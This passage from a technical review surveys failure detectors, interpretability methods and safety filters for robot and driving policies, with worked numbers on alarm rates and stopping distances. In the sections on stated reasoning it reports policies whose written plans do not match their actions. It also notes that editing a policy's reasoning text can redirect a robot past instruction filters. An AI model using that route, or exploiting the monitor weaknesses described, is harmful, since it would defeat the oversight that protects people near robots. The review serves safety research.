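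FIPER's first signal uses random network distillation (RND) to measure how unfamiliar the current observation is. The designers fix the random weights of one network and train a second network to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The two networks' outputs are close on familiar observations but differ more on unfamiliar ones, which the second network was not trained on. The score is the size of this difference. Both networks take the policy's own encoding of the camera image as input, so the score reflects changes that affect what the policy acts on.

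The second signal measures how scattered the policy's possible movements are. FIPER generates many movements from fresh noise for the same observation, sorts the predicted gripper positions into bins along each coordinate, and computes their entropy:

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of samples in bin $i$. Suppose half the samples pass a kettle on the left and half on the right. Their variance is large, although the policy is following two perfectly good routes. The entropy is only 1 bit if each group falls in a single bin. If the samples spread evenly over sixteen bins, it rises to 4 bits.

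FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. Either score can be high without a failure, because policies handle many unfamiliar scenes well and movements can scatter briefly in a successful run when the demonstrators did the task in different ways. Requiring both totals to be high filters out many of these cases, and the window keeps one odd camera frame from triggering an alarm.

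Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They used 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real one. To provoke failures, they changed conditions such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the chair. FIPER reached a balanced accuracy of 78%, which is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag. The best earlier method, logpZO, reached 69%. It comes from FAIL-Detect, a 2025 system by Xu and colleagues that learns the distribution of observations in successful runs and flags unlikely ones.

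FIPER caught 92% of failures in its most accurate setting, which uses a separate threshold for each step. FIPER's guarantee doesn't cover this setting, because each step adds another chance for a successful run to cross a threshold. With the kind of threshold that SAFE uses, which the guarantee does cover, FIPER caught 72%.

Even then, 16% of successful runs triggered an alarm, while the target rates ranged from 1% to 10% and averaged 5.5%. Much of the excess is unsurprising, since the test included changed conditions that the guarantee doesn't cover. The real tasks also had too few calibration runs. With ten runs, conformal prediction cannot guarantee an error rate below one in eleven, or about 9%.

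These tests used a separate policy for each task. Römer, Kobras and colleagues expect FIPER to work on VLAs but left that to future work.

### How many alarms are true

Suppose a robot does 1,000 runs and 5% of them would fail. A detector catches 70% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of successful runs. It catches 35 of the 50 failing runs, misses the other 15, and interrupts 95 of the 950 successful ones. Someone who answers all 130 alarms finds a real problem in 35 of them, or 27%.

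The next table repeats the calculation with FIPER's measured rates. Those rates come from tests with deliberately changed conditions, so a robot in familiar surroundings would probably cause fewer false alarms.

| Detector | Failures caught | Successes interrupted | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 70% | 10% | 35 | 95 | 15 |
| FIPER, both signals, guaranteed threshold | 72% | 16% | 36 | 152 | 14 |
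| FIPER, both signals, separate threshold per step | 92% | 35% | 46 | about 333 | 4 |
| FIPER, either signal, guaranteed threshold | 98% | 82% | 49 | 779 | 1 |

The share of alarms that are correct also depends heavily on how often the robot fails. In Gu and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA failed in 46% of its LIBERO runs. At that rate, 86% of the alarms from the detector in the worked example would be correct. If the robot failed less often, each alarm from the same detector would be less likely to be correct. ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy don't show this, because neither depends on how common failures are.

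Whether 95 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. They hardly matter if the robot just pauses and looks again, but a person who has to walk over each time may stop taking alarms seriously. Where a failure could endanger people, Römer, Kobras and colleagues suggest raising an alarm on either signal and using a stricter threshold than the one in the last row. With that threshold, FIPER caught 93% of failures and interrupted 57% of successes.

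### Comparing slightly different policies

Lee and Har look for gaps in what a VLA policy has learned. They make four variants of the policy by adding small random changes to its weights, then give the original and the variants the same observation and starting noise. As with separately trained policies, a large variance among the outputs counts as a warning.

They tested this on π0.5, a successor to π0, in 6,000 simulated runs with changed object positions, surroundings or object appearance. The new method's average ROC-AUC was 86.6, compared with 84.3 for FIPER's entropy signal, 81.4 for the plain variance of sampled movements, and 73.6 for FIPER's unfamiliarity signal. The new method and the entropy signal each came first in five of the twelve task groups.

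The method needs no training, but the size of its weight changes needs tuning. When Lee and Har tripled that size on a real arm, the ROC-AUC fell from 75 to 40. They chose the size using 30 runs, ten of them failures, so the method still needed some failure data.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare a small ensemble of separately trained models. At each refining step, a flow-matching policy computes a velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which the numbers should change. Their method follows one model's refinement and measures how far the other models' velocities differ at the same points. The justification is an identity for two flow-matching distributions $p^1$ and $p^2$ with velocities $u^1$ and $u^2$:

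$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1 \,\|\, p^2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert u^1_s - u^2_s \rVert^2\right] ds$$

The left side, the KL divergence, measures how much the two distributions of movements differ. On the right, $s$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished movement), so differences late in the refinement count more. Averaging this quantity over all pairs of models gives an approximate upper bound on epistemic uncertainty. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues report that it detects failures eight percentage points more accurately than existing methods.

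Ahmed and Begum found nearly the opposite when they trained five policies from different random starts and used the variance across the policies' actions to detect unsafe steps in a candy-picking task. The ROC-AUC was 52.5, hardly better than the 50 expected from guessing, because the five policies tended to produce the same wrong action.

The kinds of failure studied may explain the difference. Ahmed and Begum studied a policy that often failed close to its training conditions, while Lee and Har deliberately changed the conditions. Comparing models can reveal that the training data left something open, such as how to grasp a bowl with a lid, but it can't reveal a mistake that the data led every model to make. A safety case that relies on model disagreement therefore needs separate evidence about shared mistakes.

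Results for unfamiliarity also conflict. Lee and Har trained a real arm to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black one. FIPER's unfamiliarity signal scored highest at 94.8, followed by Lee and Har's own method at 86.2 and FIPER's entropy signal at 71.6. In the simulated tests, the entropy signal had scored higher than the unfamiliarity signal. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity tracks failure more closely when there is only one task. Gu and colleagues' results fit that explanation, since an RND detector on their real arm scored 62 on familiar tasks and 46 on new ones. But the cup test had only 50 runs, and a maker would need to repeat the comparison on its own tasks before choosing a detector.

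### Training the detector for changed conditions

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) keep SAFE's design but change its data. They run the VLA again with distracting objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions, then add the new runs to the training set, the calibration set or both.

This improved on SAFE in simulation and on a real arm. With π0-FAST on the real arm, for example, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81. F1 combines the share of alarms that are true with the share of failures caught, and 1 is perfect. Rajaprakash and colleagues average it over nine settings of $\alpha$, from 10% to 90%.

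On the real arm with π0, SAFE had an F1 score of 0.41 and SAFECAST 0.54, while a trivial detector that raised an alarm in every run would have scored 0.73. Such a detector does well on F1 when most runs fail, and judging by its score, about 58% of these did. It would be useless in practice, but SAFE and SAFECAST still scored below it, which shows how poorly they worked with π0.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report ROC-AUC, but they compute it from the nine settings alone. On their scale a constant alarm scores 0 rather than 50, so their figures can't be compared with those of Gu and colleagues.

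SAFECAST found that a detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs did better than one trained on the small set of real runs available. This is useful because failures in simulation cause no damage. However, the paper states that the method does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary changes, and that it may still do badly in conditions unlike those added. A designer would have to anticipate a change such as an owner remounting the camera and include it in those conditions.

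### Choosing among possible movements

A detector's score can also influence what the robot does before anything goes wrong. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) has the VLA generate several candidate movements, predicts how far each one departs from what a human demonstrator would have done, and executes the one with the smallest predicted departure. A second monitor measures how far the VLA's internal state is from its states in normal runs and can pause the robot. The paper also describes another system, INSIGHT, which uses a VLA's internal uncertainty signals to decide when to ask for help.

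SentryVLA uses conformal prediction to put an upper bound on each candidate movement's departure, but the guarantee applies to a single candidate drawn at random. Picking the candidate with the lowest predicted departure favours candidates whose departure the model has underestimated, so the chosen movement may exceed its bound more often than the stated rate. The conformal step adds the same amount to every candidate's score, so it does not affect which movement the robot executes.

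### Task success assurance

Ahmed and Begum argue for a stricter use of such scores. They define task success assurance as a yes-or-no judgement of whether the robot will carry out the task the way it learned from demonstrations. In their view, an imitation policy should not run without that assurance.

Their system, TAIL-Safe, scores each moment on whether the object is in view, whether it looks like the objects in training, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A small network learns how much each criterion should count at each stage, since the hand necessarily blocks the view during a grasp. A second network, $Q$, predicts the lowest combined score $h$ that the rest of the run will reach:

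$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \min\big(h(s_t,a_t),\ \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ is the action and $\gamma$ is a discount on later steps. A negative value means the run will probably fail at some point, even if everything looks fine now.

Ahmed and Begum collected the necessary failures in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the scene built from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They ran the policy there about 500 times per task with displaced objects and added noise, and about 40% of the runs failed. On held-out data, $Q$ reached a ROC-AUC of 99.3 and rated 0.84% of unsafe cases as safe. Warnings came on average 0.4 seconds before a failure.

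That figure is far above SAFE's 64 on a real arm, but the problems are very different. TAIL-Safe uses a separate model for each task and scene, while SAFE was tested on tasks that were not in its training data.

TAIL-Safe also corrects the movement when $Q$ turns negative, as a safety filter does. With the corrections, the real robot succeeded in all 50 trials of each of two tabletop tasks, compared with 20% to 25% of trials without them. Fifty successes per task don't rule out occasional failures. The digital twin also modeled contact somewhat too favorably. Ahmed and Begum report that it had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

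## Reading what a policy has learned: extracted rules, internal features and stated reasoning

A failure detector can warn that a run is going wrong, but its score doesn't show what the policy was relying on or whether the same mistake would recur in another setting. Researchers have tried to find this out by copying a policy into explicit rules, by identifying meaningful features among its internal values, and by training it to write out a plan before it moves. Each method gives an assessor something to read, but the rules, features or plans can support a safety case only if they also determine what the robot does.

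### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on measured numbers (is the ball to the left of the paddle?) that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained trees to imitate neural networks that already performed a task well. Their algorithm, VIPER, works in rounds:

1. The network controls the system while VIPER records each situation and the action the network takes in it.
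2. VIPER trains a tree on these examples.
3. The tree takes control, makes mistakes and gets into new situations. VIPER records those too, along with the action the network would have taken.
4. VIPER trains a new tree on all the examples so far and repeats the process. At the end, it keeps the tree that performs best.

Step 3 counters compounding errors, because the examples come to include the situations that the tree's own mistakes lead to. An earlier algorithm, DAgger, already worked this way. VIPER adds a weight for each situation $s$:

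$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the total reward that the network would collect from $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if it took action $a$ first. The difference is how much reward the worst action would lose. In the Atari game Pong, it is close to zero while the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to this weight, so the tree doesn't grow extra branches for situations where any action will do. To play Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for DAgger. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

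Trees are useful because software can prove things about them. Bastani and colleagues used a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the fourth side. The ball travels in straight lines between bounces, and each leaf of the tree fixes one paddle movement, so a finite set of linear equations describes the whole game. A logic solver searched for any start in the upper half of the screen from which the ball would fail to return there within 40 steps. If there is no such start, the tree can never lose, because the same guarantee applies each time the ball returns.

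The solver found a losing start. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it, although the tree had scored perfectly in ordinary play. Bastani and colleagues added one node to the tree, ran the solver again and proved that no losing start remained. Each check took less than five seconds.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Score compared with the network | What they proved |
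|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | equal | The pole stays up for ten time steps, under simplified physics |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | equal | The tree never loses, after the repair |
| Atari Pong | 769 | equal | Small changes in the input don't change the action, at five sampled states |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 96% | nothing reported |

The proofs apply to the tree, not to the network it was copied from. In simplified Pong, the original network did not lose from the starting state where the tree lost, but Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot know whether it would lose from others. A robot therefore has to run the tree to benefit from the proof.

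A tree that can be verified can still be too hard for people to read. The half-cheetah tree contains 4,878 tests, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through deep trees by hand, even though a computer can list the tests behind any single action.

VIPER does not extend to a VLA in any obvious way. Its trees take a few numbers, such as positions and speeds, while a VLA takes camera images. A tree that took images would test the brightness of single pixels, which would mean nothing to a reader. A detector could convert the image into positions first, but the proof would then assume that the detector is right. The proof also needs equations for the physics, which an engineer can write for a bouncing ball but hardly for a gripper closing on a wet bowl. Bastani and colleagues consider both requirements reasonable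 for safety-critical systems, which is plausible for a small component that uses distance and speed to decide when to brake, but not for a policy that tidies a kitchen.

### Finding and changing features inside a VLA

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, leave the network as it is and look for parts with a recognisable meaning. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which internal computations produce a network's output. Their method uses the fact that a VLA starts out as a model that produces words and keeps its vocabulary when it learns to produce movements. In each layer, one block of the network computes a weighted sum:

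$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

The vectors $w_i$ are fixed after training, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly each one contributes for the input $x$. Häon and colleagues treat each vector as if it were the network's final output and list the words it would make most likely. One vector in π0, for example, gives "tough", "strength" and "toughness". In a random sample from every layer, vectors with a recognisable theme were about as common in π0 as in the vision-language model it was built from, so learning to move a robot had apparently left most of the older concepts in place.

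To steer the policy, they pick a few vectors with the same theme and hold their weights $f_i$ at a fixed high value while the robot runs, without retraining. In simulation, they did this with 10 or 20 of OpenVLA's roughly 352,000 vectors on LIBERO's ten long tasks. The gripper moved 28% further on average with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones, and 149% further in the best setting. The effect varied by setting, with standardised effect sizes from about zero to 1.4.

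The results on a real arm were more mixed. Häon and colleagues trained π0-FAST on demonstrations in which people carried a toy penguin at different heights, or a toy seal at different speeds, with instructions that didn't mention height or speed. They steered the model with six vectors at a time, over ten runs per condition. The "low" vectors produced the lowest lifts and the "slow" vectors the smallest movements, and both had more effect than adding the same words to the instruction. Random vectors changed little, which suggests that the meaning of the selected vectors mattered. But the "high" and "fast" vectors had about the same results as no steering.

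In the speed test, the researchers ran every version of the policy side by side but sent the arm only the unsteered movements, and recorded what the steered versions would have done. This shows that the "slow" vectors change the policy's output, but not whether a robot steered this way would still finish its task at a slower speed.

The labels can also be misleading. Half of the six "slow" vectors were chosen for words such as "safe" and "safety", and two of the six "low" vectors have "high" among their top words. An engineer who saw the "safe" vectors active could not conclude that the movement was safe. Häon and colleagues warn that one group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

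A policy's internal states are hard to interpret partly because a network represents more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that the autoencoder learns more directions than the layer has coordinates and rebuilds each internal state from only a few of them. A person can then name a direction by looking at the situations in which it is active. To test whether the policy uses that direction, researchers fix it at a large value while the policy runs and check whether the output changes.

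This test is needed because a policy can hold information without acting on it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a fact from a network's internal states. The probes recovered the policies' grounding, the link between words and things in the scene, with over 99% accuracy. The paper locates the fault later in the model, in the part that produces the action. That would help explain why the policies that Fei and colleagues tested kept reaching for the alphabet soup after the instruction had changed to tomato sauce. An assessor who found "tomato sauce" represented inside such a policy could not conclude from this that the arm was about to reach for it.

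Newer methods test where in a policy information starts to affect the movement. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) changes only the instruction, keeping the images and starting noise fixed, and uses the policy's own output stage to decode a movement after each layer. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another to find which ones change the result.

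Unlike tree extraction, these methods work on policies with billions of weights. They show that a certain quantity affects the movement in the conditions tested, but they can't rule out that something unnamed affects it too. For example, in a study of five VLAs by Grant and colleagues, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* summarises, averaging a model's internal states over all its inputs destroyed information that it needed for acting, yet the reconstruction still scored well. The analysis also doesn't carry over easily from one model to the next because, as *Not All Features Are Created Equal* points out, each sparse autoencoder has its own set of features. A maker who replaced the policy would have to repeat the analysis. This matters less for an alarm, because SAFE uses internal features without having to name them.

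### Training the policy to state its plan

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA to produce text before each action. The policy restates the task, lists a plan, picks the current step, names a direction such as "move left", and gives the positions of the gripper and the objects in the image. Each action then takes about 350 tokens instead of 7, so they speed up the policy by keeping parts of the text fixed for several actions.

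On a real arm, the reasoning policy succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 44% for a version trained on the same robot data without reasoning. From an unfamiliar camera position, the rates were 64% and 30%. The policy's written reasoning can also help diagnose failures. For example, when the robot failed to pick up a screwdriver, the text showed that the policy had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. But Zawalski and colleagues caution that the policy could state one plan and carry out another.

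The way the training text was produced is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Software computed the direction labels from how the arm moved over the next four steps, and a language model then wrote a plan and a short justification to fit. The reasons in the training data are therefore explanations of movements that people had already made. A policy trained on them learns to produce an explanation and a movement that fit together, but nothing in the training requires the movement to depend on the explanation.

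Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that selects the action. The higher success rates show that embodied chain-of-thought is functional, but an assessor relying on the text also needs it to be faithful.

### Editing the text and watching the motion

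If a driving policy's text determines its path, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" should produce a right turn even if the camera image stays the same. Foutter and colleagues use this kind of edit to define faithfulness.

Some tests remove the reasoning text instead. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) deleted its small policy's reasoning, and the success rate fell to zero. This shows that the policy needs some text in that place, but it may have failed only because the input no longer looked like its training data. *Fast ECoT* (2025) interrupts the reasoning at different points, forces an immediate action and measures how far it differs from the final one. The action changed little when the policy skipped its reasoning entirely. The paper suggests this is because the policy was built on OpenVLA, which acts without reasoning.

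Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, ran the most informative test on a robot arm, though only in simulation. They used DeepThinkVLA, which generates a short reasoning text before every ten actions, on ten LIBERO tasks that share one scene, so the image doesn't show which task the robot should do. They swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box", and ran 600 trials per condition.

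| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 97.3% |
| correct | object names swapped | 76.5% |
| object names swapped | generated from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| object names swapped | correct text put back in | 59.3% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the reasoning, because the robot received the same wrong instruction in both. Restoring the correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points on average and helped on all ten tasks. This shows that the reasoning influenced the robot's actions and did not just describe them.

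However, the text was far from the only influence. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues had predicted that the correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but success fell 38 points short of that rate. Part of the gap may come from their method of inserting the text, which duplicated the markers around it. The reasoning also mattered less in LIBERO's other three groups of tasks, where the scene itself suggests the task. Swapping names in the reasoning lowered success there by only 3 to 6 points.

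*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that, in experiments by Trinh and colleagues, DeepThinkVLA's actions responded to the objects named in its stated reasoning but not to spatial terms or the order of the steps. An assessor could therefore give some weight to "pick up the plastic bowl" in such reasoning, but not to "pass the kettle on the left".

An editable text is also a security risk, because anyone who can change it before the robot acts on it can redirect the robot. Trinh and colleagues point out that filters on the user's instructions would not detect such a change.

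### Driving policies and their stated reasons

Several newer driving policies reason in text. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025), for example, presents a model that proposes a manoeuvre, reasons about its consequences, and can revise it before generating a path. Tests of other driving models have mostly found a weak link between the text and the path.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) edited the reasoning of four models and, separately, removed objects from their camera images. In AutoVLA and ORION, the path depended more on the presence and wording of the reasoning text than on its content about driving. Two Alpamayo models from NVIDIA did respond to the content, but their paths did not reliably go left or right when the text described such a move.

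*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested one of these models, Alpamayo 1.5, by hiding different inputs from the part that draws the path. Hiding the reasoning made no measurable difference in any configuration. This result is less favourable than the earlier one, but the two may be compatible, because a model that can fall back on the camera image when the text is missing might still react to text that contradicts the image. An assessor would want both tests, since a model can appear to ignore its reasoning in one and respond to it in the other.

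Foutter and colleagues tested driving models in emergencies by using an image generator to insert hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, into 66 driving scenes. Another AI model judged the responses. Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned the hazard appropriately in 16.9% of scenes and changed its path appropriately in 15.4%, but did both in only 4.6%. In one scene, it stated that it would yield to the cyclist and then steered without slowing down. None of the models had trained on generated images, so these rates are a poor measure of how well they drive on real roads, but the results do show that a sensible statement about a hazard is poor evidence that the car will brake.

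Training can make a policy's stated reasoning agree better with its planned path. Foutter and colleagues trained a model called Pinocchio to spot contradictions between the scene, the reasoning and the path, then rewarded a driving policy for avoiding them. On unmodified scenes from Germany, 61% of this policy's responses contained no contradiction, compared with 43% for a policy trained only for accurate paths, but its path error was about 4% larger. On the scenes with inserted hazards, the new policy responded consistently in 7.6%, or about five scenes, compared with three for Alpamayo.

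Foutter and colleagues show that consistency between a policy's stated reasoning and its actions is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the policy could choose the path in some other way and generate text to match. The same limit applies to run-time checks. *Do What You Say* (2025) proposes checking, while the robot runs, whether its actions match its stated plan. This could catch a car that announces a stop and then speeds up, which is useful whatever caused the mismatch, but not one that brakes for the wrong reason and states a good one.

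A model's stated reasons also do not guarantee that it has identified what matters in a scene. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) masked objects in driving scenes and compared vision-language models with people. People changed their decision only when the masked object was relevant to it, whereas the models changed theirs about equally often for relevant and irrelevant objects.

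### Whether explanations help people

The clearest measured benefit of stated reasoning is that people can correct a policy through it. Zawalski and colleagues tested this on their hardest tasks, where the reasoning policy succeeded 32% of the time. They let a person interrupt each run once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". A language model then rewrote the policy's reasoning to reflect the remark, and the policy kept the new text for five steps. The success rate rose to 80%. Policies without reasoning improved less when the researchers added the same kind of remark to their instructions.

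This shows that the text is a good way to give corrections, but not that reading it helped the person decide what to correct, because the person could also see the robot. Someone who tells the robot to release the mushroom may only have noticed that it was still holding the mushroom. Testing whether the reasoning helped would require comparing people who see it with people who see only the robot.

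It is harder to assess whether these methods help people predict what a robot will do. Bastani, Häon, Zawalski and their colleagues all describe their methods as making policies easier to verify, understand or correct, but none of them measured whether people's predictions improved. Such a test would have to include runs in which the stated reasons are wrong, because a convincing but wrong explanation could make people's predictions worse than no explanation would.

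People may also disagree about whether an explanation is any good. Foutter and colleagues asked four people to judge 100 of the driving texts and measured their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.69 on whether the stated manoeuvre followed from the justification, but 0.48 on whether the text described the scene correctly. These judges could study each case at leisure, so a safety case that relies on someone noticing bad reasoning while the robot is moving would need evidence from people working at that speed.

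## Safety filters: a checked controller that overrides the learned one

An alarm like SAFE's prevents harm only if something acts on it in time, and a faithful explanation doesn't stop an arm that is already moving. A safety filter intervenes by itself. It checks whether a policy's action could lead to harm and, if so, substitutes another one. This check doesn't require an explanation of why the policy produced the action.

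### The Simplex pattern

The learned policy proposes an action, and a monitor predicts whether the robot could still avoid harm after carrying it out. If not, a fallback controller that engineers have checked separately takes over until the danger has passed. This is called the Simplex pattern. Run-time assurance is the broader term for supervising a controller in this way while it operates.

Some fighter jets already have a safety filter, called automatic ground collision avoidance. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). It protects human pilots, who can become disoriented or lose consciousness in hard manoeuvres, but it would also work with a neural network flying the aircraft, because it depends only on where the aircraft is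 heading.

A safety filter makes the safety case smaller. The maker has to show, to the reliability level that technical standards require, that the monitor and the fallback work whatever the policy proposes, but doesn't have to make any claim about the policy itself. The maker can therefore retrain the policy without redoing the safety case. The filter only prevents the harms that its monitor checks for, so the robot may still fail at its task.

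The fallback can be harder to design than the monitor. A wheeled robot can usually just stop, but a walking robot that freezes in mid-step may fall over. A jet cannot stop in flight, so its fallback has to be something it can keep doing, such as flying level.

### Safe sets and stopping distances

A monitor that waits for harm to occur acts too late. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use the example of a robot lifting an open bag of Skittles. The failure set contains every situation in which sweets are already on the table. The unsafe set also contains situations in which the robot has pulled up the bottom of the bag so quickly that the sweets will spill whatever it does next.

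The safe set contains all the remaining situations. From any of them, at least one available action keeps the robot inside the set, a property called control invariance. If the robot starts inside the set, a filter can therefore keep it safe indefinitely by substituting such an action whenever the policy's action would take the robot outside.

Suppose a robot rolls towards a person at 1.5 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s². It needs

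$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 3} = 0.375 \text{ m}$$

to stop, where $v$ is its speed and $b$ its braking. At a distance of 0.3 m it has not touched anyone, but it is already in the unsafe set. If sensing and computing take 0.2 s, it rolls another 0.3 m before the brakes act, and it needs 0.675 m.

Uncertainty widens this margin further, because the filter has to allow for the worst case the designer considers possible. The last three rows of the table are cumulative and use made-up but plausible values.

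| Assumption | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Brakes act at once, at 3 m/s² | 0.375 m |
| Brakes act after 0.2 s | 0.675 m |
| A wet floor may reduce braking to 2 m/s² | 0.863 m |
| The person may be 0.2 m closer than measured | 1.063 m |
| The person may walk towards the robot at 1 m/s until it stops | 2.013 m |

The person's possible movement adds more to the clear space the robot needs than the delay, the wet floor and the measurement error combined. A robot that needs two metres can hardly share a kitchen with its owner, so predicting people's movement better would help a lot.

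The argument also depends on the bounds being correct. If a designer takes the bound on position error from a conformal interval with 95% coverage, the filter's guarantee is only statistical, because the person may be closer than the bound allows in up to 5% of measurements.

### Finding the safe set with reachability

The stopping distance has a simple formula because only one distance and one speed matter. For an arm with several joints, a computer usually has to work out the safe set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this with a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative exactly when situation $s$ is a failure. For the rolling robot, $\ell$ could be the distance to the person minus a few centimetres. The method then solves

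$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\Big\}$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the situation that follows action $a$. The value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. If $V(s)$ is negative, failure is unavoidable.

The computer can start with $V = \ell$ and apply the equation repeatedly. The first pass marks the situations from which the robot will fail one step later whatever it does, the second those from which it will fail within two steps, and so on until nothing changes. For the rolling robot, the boundary moves outwards until it reaches the stopping distance. The solution also gives the fallback, which is the action that leads to the highest $V$.

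TAIL-Safe's score $Q$ follows a similar equation, but it uses the next action the policy would choose, whereas reachability uses the safest one. So $Q$ predicts whether the policy will fail, while $V$ indicates whether any actions could still prevent failure.

Exact solutions are computed on a grid, and every additional quantity multiplies its size. With only 20 grid points per quantity, seven quantities require 1.28 billion points and eight require 25.6 billion. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, puts the practical limit at seven. For larger problems, researchers train a neural network to approximate $V$, but the result is no longer a proof of safety.

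### Control barrier functions

A filter based on reachability commonly leaves the policy alone until the last safe moment, then hands full control to the fallback. A control barrier function intervenes more gradually. Write the robot's motion as $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $x$ is its state and $u$ the command, and choose a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The filter accepts a command only if

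$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ \ge\ -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The condition lets the safety margin shrink no faster than a rate proportional to what remains of it, so at the edge it cannot shrink at all. The constant $\alpha$ sets the proportion. Most such filters solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted command closest to the policy's output.

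For the rolling robot without a delay, a suitable function is $h = d - v^2/2b$, the distance to the person minus the stopping distance. The condition then limits the robot's acceleration to

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $\alpha$ = 1 per second, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s may hold its speed but not accelerate when it is 1.875 m from the person. At 1.125 m it must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more, and at 0.375 m it must brake as hard as it can. A switching filter would not intervene until 0.375 m. Raising $\alpha$ to 4 per second would let the robot hold its speed until it is 0.75 m away.

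The hard part is finding a function $h$ that respects the limits of the brakes or motors. For example, this robot can't always follow a rule that caps its speed in metres per second at four times the distance in metres. When the cap is 1.5 m/s, a robot moving at that speed has to brake at 6 m/s² to stay within it, which is twice what this one can do.

Singletary and colleagues simulate a backup manoeuvre many times a second. If the simulated aircraft stays within its limits and ends in a condition the backup can maintain, such as level flight, the present state is safe. Their filter mixes the pilot's command with the backup's, giving the backup more weight as the safety margin shrinks. This method avoids both the search for a formula and the optimisation at each step.

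### Learned agents in a fighter jet

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new flight controllers. DARPA (2023), the US military's research agency, described flights in which AI agents controlled it against simulated adversaries, with a safety pilot on board to take over if anything went wrong. The team had no major problems but found some differences between the flights and the simulations.

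The X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the flights the first in-air tests of AI against a human-piloted F-16 in close-range combat. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, or little more than a second apart if that was their closing speed.

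The safety pilots could disengage the AI independently, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. That is a good sign for the agents, but it also means the dogfights didn't test the pilots' ability to take over with a second to spare. The aircraft also has an automatic protection, which the Air Force Research Laboratory calls its safety trip system. An official there says its design lets the team update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. The practical benefit of the Simplex pattern is that a trusted layer around the agent makes frequent changes to the agent acceptable.

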